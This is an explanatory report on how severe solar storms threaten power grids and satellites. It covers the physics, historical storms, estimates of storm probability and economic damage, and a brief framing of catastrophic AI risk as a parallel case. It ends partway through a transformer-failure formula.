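# What space weather preparedness teaches about governing rare, unprecedented technological catastrophes

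## What is a severe solar storm, and what is unprecedented about one today?

Space weather refers to the effects that eruptions on the Sun have on technology and people, in orbit and on the ground. Most of it goes unnoticed. Large geomagnetic storms are at the severe end of the range. In these storms, material and magnetic fields from the Sun disturb Earth's magnetic field, which can drive stray currents through power lines and disrupt satellites, navigation signals and radio. Several governments are now preparing for a storm larger than any that has struck a modern power grid. They have to set standards and spend money on preparing for it, although nobody alive has experienced such an event. To do this well, they can rely partly on physics that scientists broadly understand and partly on the record of a handful of storms, each of which hit a different set of machines.

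An eruption can send radiation, particles and plasma towards Earth at different speeds. A solar flare, a burst of X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light, reaches Earth in about eight minutes. Its effects, mainly degraded radio signals, begin as soon as anyone can see the flare, because visible light travels at the same speed. Solar energetic particles arrive tens of minutes to hours after the eruption and endanger satellites, astronauts and people in aircraft. The part of the eruption that threatens power grids is the coronal mass ejection (CME), a cloud of magnetised plasma weighing billions of tons. It takes tens of hours to days to arrive, according to NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report*.

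### From the Sun to the transformer

Whether a CME does harm depends heavily on the direction of the magnetic field inside it. If that field lines up with Earth's, even a colossal cloud slides around the planet, as Wismayer explains in *The Unseen Fury Of Solar Storms*. A southward field, opposed to Earth's, is dangerous because the two fields join, a process called magnetic reconnection, and energy pours into the space around the planet. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, by Oughton, Bor and colleagues, describes the next steps. Reconnection strengthens the ring current, which circles Earth high above the equator, and disturbs other currents in the upper atmosphere. When those currents change suddenly, so does the magnetic field at the ground. By Faraday's law, a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. The electric field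 that a storm induces in the ground is called the geoelectric field, and engineers measure it in volts per kilometre (V/km).

The geoelectric field is weak, usually a few volts per kilometre, but it becomes dangerous over long lines because the voltage along a line is roughly the field multiplied by the distance between the points where the line connects to the ground. *The Impact of the May 1921 Superstorm on American Telecommunication Systems* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 5 V/km field running parallel to a 100 km line, which produces 500 V, enough to damage equipment or injure a person. A storm induces stronger fields where the crust conducts electricity poorly.

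High-voltage lines end in transformers, and engineers connect many of these to the earth for safety. The connections complete a circuit in which current runs along the line, down through the transformer at one end, back through deep rock and up through the transformer at the other. This current is called geomagnetically induced current (GIC). It varies over minutes, as Gaunt notes in *Reducing uncertainty* (2014), while the grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. GIC therefore acts almost like direct current in a transformer, and transformers handle direct current badly.

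Transformers are vulnerable to GIC because of their iron cores. A transformer passes power from one winding to another through the magnetism of its core, which swings one way and then the other in every cycle. GIC adds a near-constant push in one direction, so for half of each cycle the core reaches the limit of the magnetism it can hold, which engineers call half-cycle saturation. The transformer then draws far more current to magnetise itself, distorts the smooth wave of the grid's voltage, and gives off harmonics, which are unwanted currents at multiples of the grid's frequency. Magnetic flux also leaks out of the core and heats parts of the transformer that should stay cool.

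The grid may then collapse. Saturated transformers absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work but keeps the voltage up, and harmonics can trip the devices that supply it. As the voltage falls, lines disconnect automatically and customers lose power. The storm may instead damage transformers more slowly, as overheating degrades the oil and paper that insulate their windings. Utilities need much longer to restore damaged equipment than to restart a collapsed grid. Gaunt cites a 2012 report by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of North American grids, that rates voltage instability as the most likely worst-case effect of a severe storm. Gaunt also points out that a collapse may protect the transformers, whereas a grid that keeps running through a lesser storm may expose them to damaging currents for long periods.

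### What past storms broke

The usual reference for an extreme solar storm is the Carrington event of September 1859. The English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a flare while recording sunspots, and a magnetic storm began 17.6 hours later. There were no power grids to damage, but the storm disrupted the telegraph. *Independent astronomer records massive solar storm in 1859*, an account by the US weather agency NOAA, reports that operators in North America and Europe could not send messages, some got electric shocks, and sparks set paper on fire. Two operators, in Boston and Portland, disconnected their batteries and kept exchanging messages using the current from the storm.

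Scientists usually rank storms by the Dst index, an hourly measure in nanoteslas (nT) of how far the ring current weakens the magnetic field at low latitudes. More negative values mean stronger storms. During the 1859 Carrington storm, the field swung beyond the range of the automatic instruments at some observatories, so Love and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, worked from readings that observers took by eye in Bombay. Their central estimate is −964 nT, with a 68% interval from −855 to −1,087 nT. Without one suspiciously extreme reading, the estimate is −866 nT. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) ranks a storm of that month with those of 1859 and May 1921 as the three largest in the observational record.

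The 1921 storm reached −907 nT. Love, Lucas and colleagues searched newspapers and trade journals and found 38 cases of damage to telegraph and telephone equipment across the United States and Canada. They list seven fires, including one of doubtful cause and one that burned down the railway station at Brewster, New York. Most of the recorded disruption occurred within about six hours. They also found one Minnesota newspaper report of damage to an electric power system, nineteen years before the storm that other writers had considered the first to affect a grid.

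By March 1989, the long wires of most concern in a solar storm were power lines. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's electricity utility, ran very long ones from northern dams to southern cities, over rock that conducts poorly. On the evening of 12 March, its operators were correcting voltage swings. At about 2:45 the next morning, seven devices that steadied the voltage on the lines from James Bay switched themselves off within a minute. Five lines tripped, and the system lost 9,450 MW of generation while serving a load of about 21,350 MW, according to the utility's statement at the time, reproduced in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*. According to Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm*, the whole grid went down in less than a minute and stayed down for more than nine hours. Six million people lost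 electricity, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS).

Québec went dark early in the storm, nearly eighteen hours before Dst reached its low point of about −594 nT. A presentation published by the US National Academies attributes the blackout to a substorm, a short burst of magnetic activity, set off by the arrival of a second CME. It places the main American effects, including damage to a transformer at Salem, later in the storm. A storm's minimum Dst is at best a rough guide to its effects on a grid, because the index tracks the ring current, while GIC depends on how fast the magnetic field changes over a particular stretch of line.

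The storms of late October 2003 did less damage, and the cause of some of it is still uncertain. About 50,000 customers in and around Malmö, in southern Sweden, lost power for an hour. *Geomagnetic storm of 29-31 October 2003* (Pulkkinen, Lindahl and colleagues, 2005) traces the outage to a protective relay, an automatic switch that disconnects equipment when it detects a fault. The relay was highly sensitive to one of the harmonics that GIC produces, and it tripped while the grid was in an abnormal switching state. In South Africa, where utilities had thought they were too far from the poles to worry, seven large transformers failed within a year. Levels of dissolved gas in their cooling oil, a sign of decaying insulation, had begun to rise around the date of the storm. Gaunt takes this as evidence that GIC began the damage, but other engineers attributed the failures to other causes. The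 timing is suggestive, but transformers fail for many reasons, and at least one damaged unit had come back from repair only that May.

The Gannon storm of 10–11 May 2024, named after the scientist Jennifer Gannon, was the largest in more than 20 years, with a Dst of −406 nT. According to *The Gannon Storm* (2026), the sunspot cluster behind it was sixteen times as wide as Earth and threw out at least seven CMEs in a few days. Much of the trouble came through satellites. *Impacts of the Extreme Gannon Geomagnetic Storm of May 2024* (Oliveira, Piersanti and colleagues, 2025) lists failures of GPS positioning and the largest upward movement of satellites that operators have ever carried out in low orbit. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) records that disrupted satellite navigation reduced farm production in the American Southwest and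 Midwest. The storm also affected power systems. Latin America saw its highest GIC on record, and the estimated current at some substations in parts of England and Wales exceeded 60 amperes. Wismayer nonetheless judges the overall harm slight.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Explaining this record takes more than a storm's strength, and risk analysts divide the factors into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the damaging event, which for a grid means the geoelectric field at a given place. Exposure is what lies in the event's path, and vulnerability is how easily those things break. Oughton and colleagues model the US grid in the same order. They compute geoelectric fields from magnetic records and surveys of the rock, then combine them with a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines to find the GIC. Finally, they estimate each transformer's chance of failing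 from its age, design and the current through it.

In Québec, resistive rock raised the hazard, long power lines raised the exposure, and protective equipment that switched off all at once made the grid vulnerable. The utility could not change the rock and could do little about the distance between its dams and its cities, but it could change the equipment. After a task force reviewed the blackout, the utility added more voltage-stabilizing devices, among other changes. Malmö's blackout was almost entirely a matter of vulnerability, since a less sensitive relay might have prevented it in the same storm. No policy can make the Sun less active, so preparation has to focus on reducing exposure and vulnerability.

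Helpfully, the geography of the hazard is fairly stable. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American record and finds that the effects on both telecommunications and power have been concentrated in the East and Midwest, and that in 1989 utilities had trouble where the ground's electrical properties favour strong geoelectric fields. Exposure has changed a great deal over the same period. Telephone and telegraph companies once strung long grounded wires across the continent. Modern communications depend much less on such lines and power transmission depends on them much more, so a repeat of the 1921 storm would mostly affect the power industry.

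### What has never happened

Earth has been through at least three storms of Carrington size since 1859. Another would be unprecedented today because none of those storms struck a society that depended on a continental high-voltage grid and satellite navigation. Schrijver, Kauristie and colleagues (2015) write in *Understanding space weather to shield society* that modern infrastructure "has not been subjected to the worst space storms that can occur", and conclude that the size of the threat is largely unknown. By the Dst index, an imperfect measure of storm strength, the 1989 storm was about two thirds as strong as the 1921 storm. The Gannon storm, which occurred when satellite receivers were widespread, was less than half as strong as the 1921 storm.

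Dependence on electricity and satellites has meanwhile grown faster than population. According to figures collected by Schrijver and colleagues, world electricity use grew by a factor of about 1.6 between 1997 and 2012 and satellite industry revenue by a factor of 4.2, while population grew by a fifth. Navigation satellites supply the time signal for mobile phone networks and power systems in some countries, and for the time stamps on financial trades. A company several steps removed from that signal may not know that it relies on it.

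Smaller storms happen often enough to provide some evidence. One analysis that Schrijver and colleagues cite attributes about 4% of the reported disturbances in the US high-voltage grid to geomagnetic activity that was strong but short of extreme. It is hard to extrapolate from these storms to an extreme one because relays trip at set levels and transformer cores saturate. A storm twice as strong might cause only slightly more disruption, or it might take down a whole network. Officials planning for an extreme storm therefore have a fair idea of the hazard from history, but they have to infer the consequences.

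Artificial intelligence could also confront governments with harm that has no precedent at full scale. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, the collapse of vital services or a lasting loss of human control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The space weather case, including its failures, comes before the discussion of whether any lessons from handling solar storms apply to that risk.

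## How is the probability of an extreme storm estimated from a short record?

The continuous hourly record of the Dst index begins in 1957. Its strongest storm, which blacked out Québec in March 1989, reached about −590 nT. Researchers usually define a Carrington-size storm as one beyond −850 nT, so the record contains none. To estimate the odds of another, they have to extend a pattern found in smaller storms into a range with no data. Published estimates of the chance in a given decade run from about 0.3% to about 12%, even though most use the same index.

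### Fitting the tail

The tail of a data set is its rare, large values. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the tail of the Dst record in steps that are typical of the field. He first grouped hourly readings into storms, because a storm that lasts a day produces 24 high readings but is only one event. He counted any unbroken run of hours beyond −100 nT as a storm and merged runs less than 48 hours apart, which left 373 storms between 1957 and 2014. He then fitted a curve to the 134 storms that passed −150 nT and extended it to −850 nT to estimate the share of storms at least that strong. Multiplying this share by the number of storms per year gives a yearly rate.

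The estimate depends mostly on the choice of curve. Under an exponential curve, each fixed increase in strength cuts the number of storms by the same fraction, so the number might halve with every extra 50 nT. Under a power law, each doubling of strength cuts the number by the same fraction, and very large storms remain much more likely. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on a scale of multiples, usually lies between the two. Roodman plots an example of each, and the three look alike over common values, but the chance of a value above 10 is 10% under his power law, 1% under his lognormal and 0.01% under his exponential. It is hard to tell which curve is right from a few decades of mostly moderate storms.

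Some fits give absurd results. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (2012) cites an exponential fit to the storms of 1957 to 2008. Under that fit, only one storm in 10²³ would reach −1,760 nT, an early estimate for the Carrington event. Even with several storms a year, the expected wait for one that strong would be far longer than the age of the universe.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to avoid picking the curve in advance. Averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of where the quantities came from, and there is a similar result for extremes. Above a high enough threshold, nearly all tails approach one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If X is a storm's strength (ignoring the minus sign) and u is the threshold, then

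P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a fat tail like a power law's, a ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that there is a maximum no storm can exceed. The method's main attraction is that the data determine ξ, but they determine it poorly. With a threshold of 150 nT and a σ of 70 nT, which is close to Roodman's own fit, a storm that passes the threshold has a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 850 nT if ξ is zero, and a 1 in 243 chance if ξ is 0.2. Raising the threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer storms from which to estimate ξ.

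The method is still in regular use. *C-SWIM* (2026), a model of damage to satellites, applies it to 160 bursts of solar particles recorded since 1974 to estimate a 1-in-100-year burst.

### Estimates for a Carrington-size storm

The best-known estimate comes from *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012). Riley fitted power laws to several measures of space weather, assumed they hold for events larger than any in the data, and estimated about a 12% chance per decade of a storm beyond −850 nT. According to Open Philanthropy, *Wired* reported the result under the headline "1 in 8 Chance of Catastrophic Solar Megastorm by 2020".

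Roodman thinks this estimate is much too high. When he fitted a power law to the Dst storms, he got 17.6% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.4% to 31.8%. A generalized Pareto curve fitted to the same record gave 0.33%, with an interval of 0.0% to 4.0%. He prefers the second estimate because the Pareto curve fits the strongest storms better. In all four of Riley's data sets, the most extreme events fall below the fitted straight line, as they would if the true curve bends downwards and the line overestimates their frequency. Still, Roodman does not find 0.33% reassuring, because the 4.0% at the top of his interval is a serious risk if the result would be a long blackout across a continent. He also warns against drawing confidence from so short a record.

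Riley later returned to the question with Jeffrey Love of the USGS in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017), which tried two curves. A power law gave a probability of 10.3% per decade (95% interval 0.9% to 18.7%), and a lognormal gave 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%). Nearly all of the lognormal interval lies inside the power-law interval. Riley and Love add that both estimates may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

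In *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019), Moriña, Serra and colleagues instead modelled the waiting times between storms. Most earlier work had assumed that storms arrive independently at a constant average rate. Moriña and colleagues tested and rejected this assumption for storms beyond −250 nT, because very short and very long gaps were both more common than a constant rate would produce. They used the more flexible Weibull distribution and found that the typical wait grows exponentially as the threshold moves from −150 to −400 nT. Extending that trend to −850 nT gave a 0.92% chance of a storm that strong in the decade from 2018 to 2027, with a 95% interval of 0.46% to 1.88%. This interval is misleadingly narrow because it covers the error from having a limited sample of storms, but not the possibility that the trend fails between −400 and −850 nT.

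Moriña and colleagues also assume that no storm beyond −850 nT has occurred since 1859, which the historical record may contradict. The central estimate for May 1921 is −907 nT, and *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* puts the 1872 storm at −834 nT or stronger, based on data from a single station. Two storms of roughly this size in the 167 years after 1859 would mean a rate of 1.2 per century, or about an 11% chance per decade. The model of Moriña and colleagues implies only 1.4 storms beyond −800 nT in a thousand years. The old measurements are uncertain, and two storms are a weak basis for any rate, but they are a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates.

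In slides published by the National Academies, Love also estimates the probability by simple counting. He treats the Carrington event as the only one of its size since 1859 and gets 6.3% per decade, with an interval from under 0.1% to 23%. Roodman quotes Love's summary that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely", but objects that starting the count in the year of a great storm inflates the rate, and that counting only the largest storms discards information from smaller ones.

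The estimated probability depends nearly as much on how the event is defined as on which curve is used. If the Carrington event reached −1,760 nT, as researchers once thought, Riley's estimate for a repeat falls from 12% to 1.5%. Moriña and colleagues' estimate falls from 0.92% to 0.0005%, because the tail of their curve drops off much faster.

Estimates agree better for storms that instruments have recorded. *Extreme solar events* (2022) collects published waiting times for a storm the size of March 1989, about −600 nT, which range from 25 to 60 years with a median of 55. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, used the strongest storms of eleven solar cycles, each about eleven years long, to estimate a 24.6% chance per cycle of a storm exceeding 1989's, with a 68% interval of 14.0% to 31.1%. The uncertainty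 can still be very large. Roodman's central estimate for the return period of the 1989 storm, the average interval between storms at least that strong, is 99 years, with a 95% interval of 16 to 605.

A storm's estimated rarity also depends on how the storm is measured. In *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm*, Elvidge and Themens (2024) found that the Gannon storm was a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude but a 1-in-41-year event by duration. For power grids, the more relevant measure is how fast the magnetic field changes from minute to minute, and those records are even shorter. Roodman describes a 2011 analysis of 28 European observatories, none with minute-by-minute data from before 1979. Its highest estimates of the once-a-century change were between 3,000 and 4,000 nT per minute. The largest change he could find in modern records outside the far north was 2,688 nT per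 minute, in Sweden in 1982. He concludes that a worst case extrapolated from history is about twice as bad as recent experience.

### What a return period means over ten or thirty years

A 100-year storm has about a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. If storms arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years, for a return period of T years, is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

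A 100-year storm has a 9.5% chance of occurring within ten years (t/T = 0.1) and a 25.9% chance within thirty (t/T = 0.3). The table gives the same calculation for a 250-year storm and for return periods that are ten times too long or too short.

| Return period | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 250 years | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| 100-year estimate, true value 1,000 years | 1.0% | 3.0% |
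| 250-year estimate, true value 2,500 years | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 100-year estimate, true value 10 years | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 250-year estimate, true value 25 years | 33.0% | 69.9% |

When the return period is much longer than the planning period, a tenfold error in the return period changes the probability almost tenfold. A government that expects a one-in-four chance over thirty years would probably spend differently if it believed the chance was 3%. An error in the other direction can make a remote possibility look nearly certain, but the historical record rules out the largest such errors for great storms, because people would have noticed a Carrington event every ten years.

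Published estimates differ by more than the errors in the table. If extreme storms occur at a constant rate, Riley's estimate of a 12% chance per decade corresponds to a return period of about 78 years. The 0.92% estimate by Moriña and colleagues corresponds to about 1,080 years, and Roodman's 0.33% to about 3,000 years.

Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, since storms cluster and the Sun has active and quiet periods. "The 100-year storm" is also only one point on a curve relating storm size to frequency. Schrijver (2015), in *Socio-economic hazards and impacts of space weather*, stresses that there is no gap between mild and extreme events, and that events deserve attention whether they are expected once in a few months or once in a millennium.

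### Evidence from tree rings and ice cores

Researchers can extend the short record by looking for traces of much older eruptions. When energetic particles from space hit the upper atmosphere, they create carbon-14, which trees store in that year's ring. Rings from 774 and 775 show a jump in carbon-14 about 20 times the normal variation, and Roodman reports a second jump, 60% as large, between 992 and 993. When he wrote, scientists still disagreed about whether the particles came from the Sun, another star or another galaxy. Most researchers have since concluded from beryllium and chlorine isotopes in polar ice that they came from the Sun. If so, the 774–775 flare may have been about ten times as powerful as any in modern records.

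Riley's 2012 paper included a series of particle events inferred from nitrate in polar ice cores, but according to Roodman, later work firmly rebutted the link between nitrate and solar particles.

These records extend the history of solar particles from decades to millennia, and they strongly suggest that the Sun can produce more extreme storms than anyone has observed. A survey of evidence from the Sun, other stars, the Earth and the Moon, cited by Schrijver, concluded that the Sun could produce flares up to several hundred times as energetic as those of recent decades, and particle storms at least a few times as large.

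Tree rings and ice cores do not show how strong the accompanying geomagnetic storms were. Carbon-14 measures the particles that reached the atmosphere. A geomagnetic storm depends on a CME's speed, the direction of its magnetic field and whether earlier eruptions had cleared its path, none of which leaves a mark in wood or ice. The eruption of 4 August 1972 shows how much the direction matters. *Extreme solar events* cites an estimate that this very fast CME would have caused a storm of about −1,400 nT if its field had pointed south, but it did not, and no such storm followed. The tree rings therefore cannot supply the missing points on the Dst curve, and the event of 774–775 might have come with a record geomagnetic storm or a modest one.

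### Is there a limit to Earth's response?

Researchers can also estimate the worst case by assuming an extreme solar wind (the stream of plasma that flows from the Sun) and calculating how Earth would respond. For decades this approach was somewhat reassuring, because electrical activity over the poles seemed to level off, or saturate, in strong winds after first rising in proportion to the wind's strength. Physicists proposed ten explanations and never agreed on one. *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* (Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) argues that the levelling-off is an illusion produced by errors in measuring the wind.

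Solar wind measurements usually come from NASA's Wind spacecraft, about 1.5 million km closer to the Sun than Earth. Analysts combine the solar wind's speed with the strength and direction of its magnetic field into one number, the merging electric field, in millivolts per metre (mV/m). They compare it with the polar cap index, which is calculated from magnetometer readings near the poles. The solar wind changes on its way to Earth, part of it may miss Earth, and the delay before it takes effect varies, so Wind's measurements give only a rough estimate of what drives Earth's response.

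In a large sample, errors in measuring Earth's response cancel out, but errors in measuring the solar wind that drives it do not, because extreme winds are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true strength of 10 occurs a thousand times and a true strength of 20 only ten times, and that 2% of the winds of strength 10 are misread as 20. The readings of 20 then include twenty weaker winds and ten that were truly that strong. Their average true strength is 13.3, and Earth responds to the true strength, not the reading. An analyst who trusts the readings therefore sees a weak response to a wind of 20 and concludes that Earth has stopped responding in proportion. This effect is called regression to the mean. When a measurement is extreme and uncertain, the true value is probably less extreme.

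Sivadas and colleagues measured the errors by comparing Wind's data with readings from satellites much closer to Earth, such as NASA's THEMIS and MMS. The random error was at least 30% of the true value, and it grew with the strength of the wind up to about 12 mV/m. The delay between the wind's arrival at the outer edge of Earth's magnetic environment and its effect over the poles averaged 17 minutes but could reach 50. The researchers put these errors into a simulation in which Earth's response was strictly proportional to the true wind. The simulated measurements levelled off almost exactly as the real ones from 1995 to 2019 had. When they replaced each real reading with the average true value that the simulation gave for it, the relationship became a straight line up to 15 mV/m. The same correction straightened the response of the westward auroral electrojet, a high-altitude current that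 other instruments track independently.

The headline result, that an extreme storm could have twice the impact previously thought, comes from extending the straight line beyond these data, to about 25 mV/m. Sivadas and colleagues say that above 15 mV/m there are too few measurements to establish the shape of the relationship, so saturation might still set in above that level. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee at first doubted that the result would survive different assumptions about the errors. Further tests mostly settled that, but the referee still held that the work showed only that measurement error *can* account for the apparent saturation, not that it accounts for all of it. Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute told Physics Today, in *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026), that the older physical models may still contain relevant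 physics. NASA, whose scientists led the study, says that more observations of strong solar wind are needed.

The finding suggests that some safety standards may underestimate extreme storms. Doğacan Öztürk, one of the paper's authors, says in the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* that industries and agencies widely use worst-case scenarios, such as a once-in-100-years storm, to set safety thresholds. How much a scenario should change depends on how its designers built it. If they started from an extreme solar wind and used a model in which Earth's response levels off, their estimate of the resulting disturbance could be too small by up to half.

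Scenarios extrapolated from ground magnetometer records, like the 100-year benchmark event in US grid regulation, do not need the same correction. Magnetometers measured the effects of past storms at the surface, whatever the solar wind was, so the Dst probabilities do not double either. Twice the current over the poles would not necessarily mean twice the GIC in a power line, because GIC depends on how quickly the field changes and on the rock below. But people who set standards from ground records have to decide how far to extrapolate beyond the largest recorded storm, and they can no longer assume that Earth's magnetic field will cap the effects of a stronger solar wind.

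## Why do estimates of the damage differ so widely?

Analysts who agreed on the size of the next extreme storm could still disagree a hundredfold or more about its cost. For the United States, prominent estimates run from $1.81 billion a day to $2 trillion in the first year. Part of that gap exists because the estimates cover different periods; a full year at $1.81 billion a day would come to about $660 billion. Most of the rest comes from two assumptions that have little to do with economics: how many people lose power and for how long.

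### The main estimates

The most quoted figure, $1–2 trillion in the first year alone, comes from a workshop held in Washington in May 2008 and appears in the US National Research Council's report of it, *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008). The same estimate has recovery taking 4 to 10 years and more than 130 million people potentially affected. Schrijver objects that the report defines extreme storms only vaguely, with neither a magnitude nor a frequency. The Council also cautions that the views in the report are not necessarily its own. Even so, a 2025 survey from the National Academies presents the figure as the Council's estimate for a CME of Carrington size, and as the cost of repairing the damage.

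A 2013 report by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that 20 to 40 million people were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years, at a cost of $600 billion to $2.6 trillion. The length of the outage depended largely on the supply of spare transformers. Enlit World's *why space weather is the next frontier for grid resiliency* describes another Lloyd's scenario, with global losses of $2.4 trillion over five years, $755 billion of them in North America, but an "expected loss" of only $17 billion, about 140 times less than the global figure. An expected loss is normally the loss multiplied by its probability, so the two figures measure different things.

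Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014) used a model of the world economy with 187 countries and 15,909 combinations of country and industry. They assumed that the storm removes 10% of the electricity supply in the worst-hit region and that replacing transformers takes a year, then traced the effects of the shortage through international trade. They estimated the worldwide loss at $2.4–3.4 trillion over the year, about half of it outside the region that the storm hits. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) describes the storm as similar to that of 1989, while Schrijver describes it as a once-in-a-century event and calls the assumed 10% loss "obviously a hypothetical impact". The real 1989 storm did not cause a year-long shortage, and Québec had its power back within hours.

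Oughton, Skelton and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*, avoided the question of duration by estimating the cost of a single day without power. The strongest magnetic disturbances tend to lie under the aurora, which moves towards the equator as a storm grows. The study therefore drew bands of magnetic latitude across the United States and assumed that every state with its centre of population inside a band would lose all its power and all its economic output. A band centred on 55° covers 8% of the population and costs $6.2 billion a day. Moving it five degrees south, over New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, raises the cost to $37.7 billion, and moving it another five degrees south lowers it to $16.5 billion. A band nearly three times as wide covers 66% of the population and costs $41.5 billion. California keeps its power in every scenario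 because so many of its people live in the south of the state that its centre of population falls outside all the bands.

| Estimate | Storm | Outage | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council (2008) | "Severe", strength unstated | Over 130 million people potentially affected; recovery in 4–10 years | Estimate given at a workshop | $1–2 trillion in the first year |
| Lloyd's (2013) | Extreme | 20–40 million people, up to 1–2 years | Insurance scenario | $0.6–2.6 trillion in total |
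| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014) | Like 1989, or once a century | 10% of supply in one region for up to a year | Model of world trade | $2.4–3.4 trillion worldwide over a year |
| Oughton and colleagues (2017) | Extreme, in four positions | All power in states with 8–66% of the US population | State output plus supply chains | $6.2–41.5 billion a day in the US |
| Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2026) | 1 in 250 years | 5.1 million people, calculated from transformer failures | Physics, engineering and economics combined | $1.81 billion a day in the US |

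The 2017 paper converts two of the older estimates to daily figures for the United States. The estimate by Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues becomes $25 billion a day and the Lloyd's estimate becomes $37.5 billion, both within the paper's own range.

Estimates also differ in how much of the loss beyond the blackout they include. In the 2017 scenarios, an average of about 49% of the total loss occurred inside the blackout area, and the rest fell on suppliers and customers elsewhere. The share outside can be much larger. Verma and colleagues cite a 2018 European study of two bursts of magnetic activity over western Europe, which put direct losses at €9.3 billion and global costs at €787–1,108 billion. They attribute the gap to how that study treated international trade and recovery.

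The US daily totals are far apart because the 2017 paper assumes that between 8% and 66% of Americans lose power, while the 2026 model puts the share at about 1.5%. The losses per person are much closer. Dividing each total by the number of people without power gives about $200–270 per person per day for the four 2017 scenarios, in 2011 dollars, and about $355 for the 2026 model. Inflation explains much of that difference.

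### Would transformers burn out, or would the grid collapse first?

Engineers disagree about what an extreme solar storm would break, and so about how long an outage would last. John Kappenman, an engineer who has long studied solar storms and power grids, expects such a storm to destroy many large transformers and leave people without electricity for years. In IEEE Spectrum (2012), he argued that storms up to ten times as powerful as that of 1989 have already struck Earth, and that the next one will be among the worst disasters in recorded history. Others expect the grid's voltage to collapse early in the storm, which would disconnect the transformers and protect them. Operators could then restart the system within hours or days.

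If Kappenman is right about the damage, long outages would be hard to avoid, because large transformers are custom-made and slow to replace. According to Oughton and colleagues, one made in the United States normally takes 5 to 12 months to arrive and an imported one 6 to 16, and moving something so heavy requires special vehicles and permits. If dozens of utilities ordered replacements in the same week, some would wait much longer.

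There is evidence that storms can damage transformers. In 1989, a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey overheated and had to be taken out of service. If GIC did begin the failures in South Africa after the 2003 storms, damage can take months to appear and can occur far from the regions that utilities worry about most. Oughton and colleagues add that the transformers most at risk are the ones connecting power stations to the grid. When one fails, the station's output is lost until a replacement arrives.

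The evidence for collapse comes mainly from Québec in 1989. Harmonics tripped the devices that supported the grid's voltage, and the voltage collapsed, but power was back the same day. The episode cost the utility about $13.2 million, including $6.5 million in equipment damage. Malmö's blackout in 2003 was even shorter. British planners seem to expect something similar. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* describes the UK's worst-case scenario for a storm that occurs every 100 to 200 years, in which the extra currents may trip safety systems and cause regional outages.

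The same storm can collapse one grid and damage transformers in others, as happened in 1989. When Québec's grid collapsed, the magnetic field at nearby Ottawa was changing by about 435 nT per minute. The grid suffered relatively little damage. Later that day, the field changed by 450 to 560 nT per minute. Power systems to the south and west kept running, but several of their large transformers were damaged. An extreme storm would probably do both on a larger scale, collapsing grids where it was most intense and slowly damaging transformers around the edges.

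The amount of damage is harder to judge. The once-a-century estimates of up to 4,000 nT per minute are far above anything Ottawa recorded in 1989, so that year's storm does not rule out widespread destruction. On the other hand, Kappenman's factor of ten is hard to reconcile with Roodman's conclusion that the historical worst case is about twice as bad as recent experience. The known cases of damage involve a handful of transformers per storm, while outages of several years would require hundreds to fail at once.

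### Calculating the outage instead of assuming it

In September 2026, *AGU Advances* published the model by Oughton, Bor and colleagues, which uses the physics of the storm to estimate how many people lose power. The calculation has four main steps, each feeding into the next.

The model's estimate of ground electric fields starts with 92 storms since 1985. For each storm, the researchers estimated the magnetic disturbance between observatories and combined it with measurements of rock conductivity at 1,696 sites. They then took the strongest geoelectric field at each site in each storm, fitted a lognormal curve and extended it to a 1-in-250-year value. They did the same for the voltage along each power line. As Verma and colleagues point out, the resulting scenario does not follow the development of any single storm. It probably overstates the hazard, because it gives every line its 1-in-250-year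 voltage at the same moment, whereas a real storm would peak in different places at different times.

The preprint models the high-voltage grid as a large circuit of resistors, in which the storm supplies a voltage along every line, and calculates the geomagnetically induced current (GIC) at each substation. Utilities keep the details of their transformers secret, so the preprint uses 2,000 versions of the grid with randomly chosen types and numbers of transformers.

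**Transformer failure.** The model converts current into a probability of failure:

P = Φ[ln(I/θ) / β]

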